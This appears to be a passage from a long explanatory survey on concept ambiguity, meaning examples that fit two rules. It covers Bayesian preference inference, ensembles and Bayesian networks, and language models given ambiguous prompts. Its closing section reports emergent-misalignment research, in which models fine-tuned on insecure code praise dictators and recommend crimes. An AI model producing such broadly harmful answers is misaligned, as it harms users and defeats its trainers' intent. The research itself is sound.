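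If the intended concept is 1,000 bits longer than the shortcut, its posterior weight is about $10^{-301}$, and no realistic stakes would justify asking which concept was intended. A reasoner that treated some mistakes as almost infinitely bad would ask, but it would also ask about countless arbitrary exceptions.

### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

Asking for a label works for the red square because the colour and shape rules predict different answers. Armstrong and Mindermann studied a harder problem, in which a system watches what a person does and tries to work out what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward function $R$, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits if

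$$p(R) = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the person's complete behaviour. For example, a woman who keeps losing at draughts may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. A preference for simplicity would normally narrow the choice, but some absurd pairs are among the simplest.

| How the person supposedly chooses | What the person supposedly wants |
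|---|---|
| Behaves this way whatever the reward | Nothing |
| Takes the most rewarding action at each moment | Exactly what they do |
| Takes the least rewarding action at each moment | The opposite of what they do |

Any pair that fits the behaviour $\pi$ can generate it in one easy step, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. Each absurd pair adds only a few bits to that description, so in any reasonable language the absurd pairs are within a few bits of the shortest pair that fits.

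Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair people would find sensible is longer than the absurd pairs. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, for example that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so a sensible pair contains choices that the behaviour does not determine. The claim that a sensible pair is longer is a conjecture, supported by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method. If the sensible pair is even 20 bits longer, each absurd pair outweighs it by about a million to one.

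A simplicity prior provably cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description. If the two versions have equal weight, the Bayesian average reflects the conflict, but every action has an expected reward of zero, so there is no reason to help the person rather than harm them. A cautious rule does no better, because any action that is good under one version is bad under the other.

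More observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows how the person would act in every situation. Asking the person does not help either if the answer counts as behaviour, because every pair must already account for that answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions", such as what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which it cannot learn from observation alone. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they presumably share such assumptions.

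## What ensembles and sampled Bayesian networks do in practice

Developers approximate a Bayesian average by training several networks or by sampling many weight settings from the posterior. Either approach could expose concept ambiguity if some of the resulting networks sorted by colour and others by shape.

### How disagreement becomes a measure of uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random initial weights and other randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities.

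To measure disagreement, researchers use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have 50% each. If $M$ members make predictions $p^{(m)}$ with average $\bar{p}$, their epistemic uncertainty is

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)})$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual members. This counts as aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the labels that more data would not remove. The table shows this calculation for ten networks given a red square.

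| Probability of A from each network | Average | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% from all ten | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 99.9% from nine, 0.1% from one | 90% | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 99.9% from five, 0.1% from five | 50% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 50% from all ten | 50% | 1 | 0 |

If all ten networks give 50%, the measure counts the uncertainty as randomness in the labels. But the uncertainty is epistemic, because one labelled red square would show whether A means "red" or "circle". The measure detects concept ambiguity only when different networks favour different concepts.

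Wimmer and colleagues use a coin of unknown bias to describe a dispute over whether uncertainty should work this way. One person considers every bias equally likely. Another is sure that the coin always lands the same way up, but doesn't know which. Both would give heads a 50% chance. The formula assigns the first person 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and the second 1 bit, although the first has ruled out fewer possibilities.

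### When separately trained networks agree

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports that ensembles of independently trained networks still relied only on the simplest feature in the slab data and the collages of digits and vehicles. If no member responds to the vehicle, a vehicle that conflicts with the digit cannot make the members disagree. The paper suggests that ensembles do better in practice because they combine several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than learning complicated ones.

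Mixing architectures might not help either. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would spoil a network's predictions when added to any input. In the data with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, 99.6% of the change they found was in the linear feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were all vulnerable to essentially the same change.

D'Amour and colleagues, however, found that networks trained with different random seeds can behave very differently on data from outside the training source. Both results make sense if networks agree when one feature is much simpler than the rest and disagree when two features are about equally simple.

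The two-weight network can behave this way. Suppose shape has strength 1, colour has strength $c$, and both weights start at random values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Gradient descent moves the weights only in the direction $(c, 1)$, so any initial difference at right angles to that direction survives. When the logit gap on a red circle reaches 10, the gap on a red square varies between networks, with

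$$\text{mean} = 10\,\frac{c^2-1}{c^2+1}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{2c}{\sqrt{c^2+1}}$$

A network labels the red square B if its gap is negative.

| Strength of colour relative to shape | Networks that answer B | Chance that ten networks include both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 1.1 | 26% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

An ensemble of ten would therefore almost certainly reveal the ambiguity if the features were equally strong, but almost never if colour were twice as strong. Longer training also increases agreement, because the influence of the stronger feature keeps growing while the initial difference stays the same. With a strength ratio of 1.1, the share of networks that answer B falls from 40% at a gap of 4 to 10% at a gap of 20.

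The networks split only because their initial weights were large. If those weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the features were equally strong, nearly every network would give A a probability between 43% and 57% on a red square. All the members would be unsure in the same way, so the measured epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero. Lee and colleagues saw similar blending in a small task with three input numbers, where independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of them.

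Scimeca and colleagues' experiments support the first half of the explanation. Colour needed far fewer parameters than the other cues, and all ten runs of each architecture favoured it. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because nobody knows which features D'Amour and colleagues' networks used or whether those features were similarly difficult. A direct test would train many networks while making one feature gradually simpler, and record when the networks stop differing in which feature they use.

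On photographs, an ordinary ensemble can fail even when someone provides labels to choose between its members. Lee and colleagues trained two networks on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. The ensemble's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 34.8%. Picking the better member using labels for the images on which the two disagreed most raised accuracy only to 36.0%. Apparently neither member had learned to rely mainly on the bird.

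Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, reached 82.4% by training two classifiers to fit the labels while making nearly independent predictions on unlabelled images with new combinations of features. Ordinary training does not do this. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the accuracy of such methods can fall by up to 30 percentage points if the unlabelled images contain the wrong mix of combinations.

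### An ensemble trained on a colour shortcut

In their experiment with coloured digits, Wimmer and colleagues used ensembles of three networks, and of five in a follow-up. Nothing in the training encouraged the members to disagree. Each was a small convolutional network trained for 25 epochs on 10,000 digits, with 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 as the three classes. In one version, the images were red, green or blue according to class. In another, the class determined the colour of a single pixel in the top-left corner. This colour shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and they repeated each experiment three times.

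Networks trained with a perfect colour shortcut gave confident but conflicting answers about uncoloured zeros, so epistemic uncertainty was close to its maximum and aleatoric uncertainty was close to zero. Disagreement on the same zeros varied much more in ensembles trained without a shortcut, although they had never seen a zero either.

The single coloured pixel produced weaker disagreement. When the pixel matched every label, the ensemble members began to agree again in later epochs. In the colour version, ensembles of five behaved similarly to ensembles of three. With five members and three classes, at least two members must agree, but a split of two, two and one still has a disagreement score of 0.96 out of 1.

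The figures show only the 20% of images on which each ensemble was least confident, which could exaggerate the disagreement. Three networks that each picked a class at random would give three different answers on 22% of images, more than the share shown. But Wimmer and colleagues say the networks disagree on most of the test images.

The members also disagreed on familiar digits, where the ensemble made many mistakes. The ensemble trained with a perfect colour shortcut correctly classified 41% of uncoloured digits from 1 to 9, compared with 97% for one trained without a shortcut. The members of the shortcut-trained ensemble disagreed strongly on the least confident fifth of these images.

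A red square would probably not have the same effect. The test digits were white, and white contains equal amounts of red, green and blue. A network that sorts by colour may therefore receive three equally simple cues for three different classes, so that small differences in the initial weights decide its answer. But every network that sorts by colour would label a red square A. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble members may not disagree if they all learn the same shortcut.

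### Errors that all members share

In *Position*, a paper on epistemic uncertainty, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue that current methods for estimating it are "fundamentally incomplete". One reason is that disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes. When a network predicts a number, its expected squared error on a given input has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar{f}-f)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}-\bar{f})^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

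Here $f$ is the true value, $\hat{f}$ is one network's prediction, and $\bar{f}$ is the average prediction over all possible training sets and random seeds. A deep ensemble estimates only the part of the variance that comes from the seeds. If every member is wrong by the same amount, the bias can be large while the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is zero.

The three researchers demonstrated this by training ten networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularization kept the networks from following the oscillations, so they all made similar errors on that side. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was low there, and its noise estimate was too high because it included the shared error.

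Ensembles also miss the variation between training sets. When the researchers drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each, the predictions of these 200 networks varied more than those of the ordinary ensemble.

Even this larger experiment would not reveal concept ambiguity if colour and shape were completely confounded, because all 20 datasets would contain only red circles and blue squares. If the labels referred to shape but every network sorted by colour, all 200 networks would misclassify a red square as a circle.

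*Position* recommends treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking separately for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge. For the red square, only expert knowledge would help. The paper's demonstrations use regression problems without shortcuts, so they explain how an ensemble can miss a shared shortcut but don't measure how often this happens.

### Does ordinary training sample from the posterior?

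An ensemble would approximate a Bayesian average if training found each function about as often as its posterior probability implies. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training up to a million networks on the same 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. They identified each network's function by its answers on 100 test digits, which allows about $10^{30}$ functions.

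The paper compares how often SGD finds each function with how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. Such weights could not be sampled directly, so the paper estimates how often they would produce each function with a Gaussian process that approximates very wide networks.

For the most probable functions, the two frequencies typically agreed within a factor of ten. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. Functions found in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the sample from the posterior. The average test error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the posterior. Other optimizers and architectures gave broadly similar results, though the agreement was looser with cross-entropy loss, which required a further approximation.

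This comparison used ordinary test images, and agreement on them may not extend to decoupled inputs. Every two-weight network that fits the training data gives the same answers on red circles and blue squares, so training and the posterior would match perfectly there, but they can differ greatly on red squares. When colour is three times as strong as shape, about 20% of the weight settings that fit the data classify red squares by shape, but gradient descent from the random starting weights described above reaches such a setting in only about 0.001% of runs.

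Even if training did sample from the posterior, a small ensemble could miss an improbable concept. If the shape rule had 20% of the posterior probability, ten networks would have an 89% chance of including it. If it had 0.1%, as it does when its description is 10 bits longer, the chance would be about 1%, and raising it to 95% would require about 3,000 networks.

### Sampling the weights directly

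A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled from this distribution with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a highly accurate method that simulates a particle moving through weight space. They compared the average of the sampled networks' predictions with a single network trained with weight decay and with an ensemble of ten such networks.

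When the training data do not constrain a weight, its posterior can be the same as its prior. For example, the corner pixels of the handwritten digits are black, with value zero, in every training image, so a first-layer weight connected to one of them cannot affect the training predictions. Izmailov and colleagues proved that if the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. Each sampled network therefore has a random value for this weight, which affects the prediction if noise makes the pixel nonzero in a test image. In an ordinary network, weight decay pushes the weight to zero, so the pixel does not affect the prediction.

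The same result applies to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data, provided the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors of equal width. If colour and shape have equal strength, colour minus shape is zero for every red circle and blue square, so the data determine the sum of the two weights but give no information about their difference. On a red square, the logit gap equals that difference. Half the sampled networks would therefore answer A and half would answer B, which would reveal the ambiguity in this simple case.

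With weight decay, by contrast, every member of an ensemble trained for long enough would give A a probability of 50%, so they would not disagree. This case is harder to compare with real images, because colour and shape are not single inputs to a network, and their confounding need not create a linear relation between pixels.

The random weights in a sampled network can also respond to harmless changes to an image, and Izmailov and colleagues found that this can greatly reduce accuracy. A Bayesian ResNet-20 was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with the single network's 69%.

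The Bayesian network's uncertainty did not always make up for its mistakes. In tests with a smaller network, the Bayesian average had better calibration and log loss than a single network across many kinds of corruption taken together, but it did worse on both measures on the most heavily pixelated photographs. Across severe corruptions generally, ordinary ensembles did much better than the Bayesian average on both measures.

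To improve accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that allows little variation in directions where the training inputs do not vary. This made the Bayesian networks much more robust to noise. For the coloured shapes, however, the same prior would also keep the difference between the two weights close to zero. The sampled networks would then largely agree about a red square, which would hide the ambiguity.

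Accurate sampling takes a lot of computation, and even small networks took hours on eight graphics processors. Faster methods often explore only one group of similar solutions, so they might understate the uncertainty. When Fisher and Marzouk restricted the prior to weight settings that fit the data well, the spread of the exact predictions did not shrink as the network and the training set grew in proportion. An approximation based on one of those settings would be too confident.

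### Ten pixels that match the label

In an appendix, Izmailov and colleagues report an experiment in which they altered training images of handwritten digits so that ten pixels perfectly matched the label. They then tested the networks on digits without this shortcut.

| Method | Fully connected accuracy | Convolutional accuracy | Convolutional log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.7% | 48.6% | 2.21 |
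| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% | 1.04 |
| Bayesian network | 90.8% | 64.3% | 1.33 |
| Bayesian network with the new prior | 87.0% | 64.4% | 1.45 |

The new prior did not help because the ten pixels vary a lot in the training images, so it allows large weights on them.

The convolutional ensemble's accuracy is indirect evidence that its members disagree. Averaging raised accuracy from 48.6% for a single network to 73.0%, so if that network is typical of the members, an average member must disagree with the ensemble on at least 24% of the images. The fully connected ensemble was no more accurate than a single network, so its accuracy provides no such evidence.

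An ensemble's accuracy does not show whether disagreement among its members is a useful warning. The disagreement is useful only if members disagree more on images the ensemble gets wrong than on images it gets right. If all the members ignored the shortcut, the ensemble could be accurate without giving any warning. An ensemble could also be inaccurate even though its members disagreed about every mistake.

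The log losses add a little information. Suppose a predictor matches the single convolutional network's 48.6% accuracy, always has 48.6% confidence, and splits the remaining probability equally among the other nine digits. Its log loss would be 1.82. The network's loss of 2.21 is worse, which suggests that it was often confident and wrong. The ensemble's loss of 1.04 is better than the 1.18 of a similar predictor with the ensemble's 73.0% accuracy, and the ordinary Bayesian network's 1.33 is better than the corresponding 1.44. These lower losses could mean that confidence was lower on mistakes or that the correct digit was often a close second choice.

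The test digits also had no lit shortcut pixels, so the networks had to use whatever they had learned about handwriting, and some may have learned more than others. If the lit pixels on a handwritten 3 indicated a 7, networks that relied on those pixels could all answer 7 with high confidence. Testing whether disagreement can serve as a warning would require images with such conflicts and a measure of how much more the networks disagree about them than about ordinary digits.

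## Language models given ambiguous examples

An image network that starts from random weights may never learn the second of two confounded features. Before anyone gives a large language model an example, it has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text that includes descriptions of both colour and shape. A user could write that a red circle is an A and a blue square is a B, then ask about a red square. The examples still fit two rules, one based on colour and one on shape, but the model could generate a description of both.

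People give a language model examples either by putting them in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on them.

### What the probabilities would be

A prompt often leaves open which task the user has in mind. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position*, a 2025 paper on language-model agents, that this kind of uncertainty is neither strictly aleatoric nor epistemic. If $t$ stands for a possible task, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

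$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, t)$$

This is the posterior predictive again, with tasks as the hypotheses. If only the colour and shape rules fit the examples and the colour rule has 80% of the weight, the token "A" gets a probability of 80% for a red square.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that the error from not knowing the task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, but their theorem assumes that any two tasks produce different examples. As with the Bayesian reasoner, examples that fit both rules leave the weight on each rule unchanged. If pretraining made sentiment tasks 100 times as probable as punctuation tasks, an ideal model would be 99% sure that the task was sentiment, whether it saw 16 such examples or 16,000.

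Real models may also be worse at representing an even split than a lopsided one. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that more ambiguous next-token distributions are harder for a model to learn and take more capacity to store.

### Which rule models follow

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave prompts containing 16 labelled texts to two versions of GPT-3. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could mean either sentiment or subject. They tested the models on 1,200 texts for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models generally labelled texts by sentiment, whether the competing feature was the subject, the length or the final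 punctuation mark.

The models differed on sentence pairs, where the standard task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The table shows how often each model followed a competing feature instead.

| Competing feature | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Word overlap between the sentences | 69.5% | 39.2% |
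| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may have exposed the second model to similar tasks.

Si and colleagues also replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that contradicted the standard rule. Across all their tasks, the instruction-tuned model followed the competing feature on about 52% of the test texts, up from 30.5%. After eight such examples, a Bayesian reasoner that expected 1% of labels to be wrong would have shifted its log odds by about 53 bits toward the competing feature, enough to overturn almost any initial preference. The model therefore made poor use of these examples.

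They recorded only which label the model gave the higher probability, so the results do not show how confident the models were. The shape-bias score for image networks has the same limitation.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested models and people on sentences with two features, such as an animal and an outdoor location. They saw two labelled sentences and an instruction that did not name the category that determined the label, then labelled a third sentence. People and many models were right about half the time, except that people always identified negation when it was the intended feature. When the instruction named the category, people were almost perfect and the best model came close.

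A model can average 50% on sentences where the features conflict without being unsure. If it always based its answers on the animal, it would be right when the label meant "animal" and wrong when it meant "outdoors". In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues revealed up to 20 labels one at a time. The best model did better than people, but every model did worse than an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the task and makes no mistakes afterwards.

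More recent tests use the "number game", in which a player sees a few numbers and decides which others belong with them. The numbers 2, 4 and 16 are all even and all powers of two. People tend to prefer the narrower concept, because three random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two. Up to 100, there are 50 even numbers but only 7 powers of two, so each example favours the narrower concept by a factor of about 7, and three examples favour it by about 364. Examples can therefore favour one concept even when they fit both, but this depends on how someone picked them. This method would not help a learner choose between "red" and "circular" if both concepts were equally broad.

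*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, on this game and a similar one with cities. Given only the examples, the models showed no strong preference for the narrowest concept. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. The model already knew the properties, but apparently did not compare the possible concepts until the prompt set them out. The researchers recorded yes-or-no answers, not probabilities.

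*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) came closer to measuring a probability by asking o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, about every number from 1 to 100 ten times and recording the share of "yes" answers. Bazigaran and Sohn compared the answers from o1-mini and from people with several statistical models, using a divergence from 0 (identical) to 1. A Bayesian average over concepts fitted people best by a wide margin (0.30, compared with 0.66 for picking the single concept that makes the examples most likely). Picking a single concept fitted o1-mini better than averaging did (0.42 compared with 0.49).

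This resembles standard training, which also keeps one concept. But much of the difference came from sets with a single example, where o1-mini rarely accepted any number except the one it had seen. With four examples, its answers were about as close to a standard Bayesian model as people's were.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve 480 puzzles and state the rule they had used. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved up to 77% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But the models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did.

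In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The numbers were arbitrary, but a model that reads grids as numbers can easily sort by them. Beger and colleagues asked for one rule and one answer, so the experiment does not show whether Gemini had also considered the intended rule or how confident it was.

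### Three possible warnings

A language model could signal ambiguity by giving its answer a lower probability, saying that it is unsure, or asking a clarifying question. Most evidence on these signals comes from ambiguous questions and instructions rather than from examples that fit two rules. The two problems are related, but it is probably easier to notice that a question is missing a date than that a list of examples also fits a second rule.

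For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 clear questions, then removed a detail from each so that nobody could answer it without asking for more information. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, and counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. The table shows how well each warning separated good answers from bad ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

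| Warning | Clear questions | Clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.42 |

All three became less reliable because the models usually picked one reading and answered confidently. The models' measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions they got wrong. Stated confidence was the best of the 16 methods for Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, so some models seem able to report ambiguity in words when it doesn't show in their token probabilities. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

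The models almost never asked for clarification, although other models can often recognise ambiguity when asked about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5%. Adding relevant passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

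Most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions, so part of that apparent recognition is a tendency to call everything ambiguous. But the gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking for clarification is too large for this tendency to explain. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers people find helpful, which teaches models not to raise doubts.

Newer models ask clarifying questions more often, though the rates vary widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of information tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8%, and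 no other model exceeded 5%.

Many of those questions did not address the ambiguity. The agents asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Whether an agent asks also depends heavily on its instructions. On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user had requested a review first, but in only 16% when the user had told them to act.

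When models do ask questions, the questions can be informative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that had to place a piece according to a partner's instructions. Almost all their questions named the piece they might confuse with the right one, and they asked more when their estimates were more spread out. But that spread was too weak a signal to trigger questions reliably, and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether its questions were well targeted.

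An agent that always asked would catch every ambiguity but be of little use. On clear tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unnecessary questions in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs, depending on the model. A question is the most useful of the three warnings when it names both rules, because the answer settles which one the user meant. A probability of 80% could come from an unfamiliar word or a fact the model doesn't know as easily as from ambiguity.

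A model can also look for the second rule by choosing what to test. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people are told that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and propose other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" learns little from trying 8-10-12, because it also fits the actual rule, "any increasing numbers". Trying 1-2-3 would distinguish the two rules, just as a labelled red square would distinguish colour from shape. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on games of this kind. Reasoning models generally did better than the others, but none came close to optimal play.

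### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

During fine-tuning, a model cannot ask what ambiguous examples are meant to teach. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

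The training data fitted both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "behave badly". A question about boredom is a decoupled input, because only the broad lesson calls for a harmful answer. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Bad intentions no longer explained the examples, so they no longer fitted the broad lesson.

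One explanation is that the model infers from the data what kind of author would write it. Another is that the weight changes that help with insecure code happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf tested these ideas on Qwen2.5-14B. He gave the model identical text attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and identified the directions in its internal activity that differed between the two. Many of these directions were the same across four unrelated topics before any harmful fine-tuning.

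Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding those same directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not produce a model that had learned only that behaviour.

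Nadaf found that spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misbehaviour than the separate effects combined could explain. This supports the first explanation, because a lesson about one subject can't account for bad advice in four.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether the narrow lesson is simply harder to reach. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule. None of the 29 schedules gave better broad behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, and in most of their experiments misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This suggests that ordinary training does not easily find a narrow solution, but all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space.

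Evidence on stability is less direct. In the card-sorting experiments, the loss was flatter around the solutions that image networks preferred. Nadaf looked for a similar pattern but found that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along the directions he linked to a reckless speaker as along random ones. He did not compare a finished broad solution with a finished narrow one, so his result does not show which is more stable.

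He also measured how the first training step changed the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code raised it only slightly more than the security-course version did, and harmless conversations raised it more than either. After 375 steps, models trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on insecure code. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found therefore did not appear in this model's written answers.

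Some broad misbehaviour may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the most popular answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and still saw some broad misalignment, though less than with the least popular answers. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts whose structure resembles the training prompts. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark published in November 2026, researchers still disagree about why the narrow data generalise so broadly.

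These studies count misaligned answers or compare the probabilities of prewritten answers. Neither method measures how confident the model is that its trainers meant the broad lesson. A 20% rate of misaligned answers shows that asking repeatedly can reveal a split that a single answer would not. Repetition would reveal no split in the red square example, because a colour-only network gives the same label every time.

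### Whether pretraining eases the problem

Pretraining could ease concept ambiguity by supplying the concepts people use. "Positive review" takes many words to define in terms of letters and punctuation, but it is a simple concept for a model trained on millions of reviews. In Bayesian terms, pretraining changes the description language. The GPT-3 results on sentiment and the instruction-tuned model's preference for the standard task on sentence pairs both support this view.

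But a different description language still makes one concept the simplest, and that concept may not be the intended one. The base GPT-3 model sorted sentence pairs by their source, and Gemini sorted objects by colour codes. In emergent misalignment, the unintended lesson may be a human concept. A network trained from scratch on insecure code could not learn to praise dictators, because it would have no concept of a dictator. Nadaf's model already represented a reckless speaker before he fine-tuned it on harmful data, although he could not tell whether that representation came from pretraining or later instruction tuning.

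The evidence therefore suggests that pretraining changes which concept is simplest. Pretraining also enables language models to describe the alternatives, which the image networks cannot do. GPT-4o used this ability when the prompt listed each number's properties, and the models Su and Cardie tested used it when asked to judge a question. A developer could ask a model for every simple rule that fits a set of examples, then check whether those rules give different answers for the inputs that matter. This requires no labelled red squares, but it works only if the model's list includes the intended rule.
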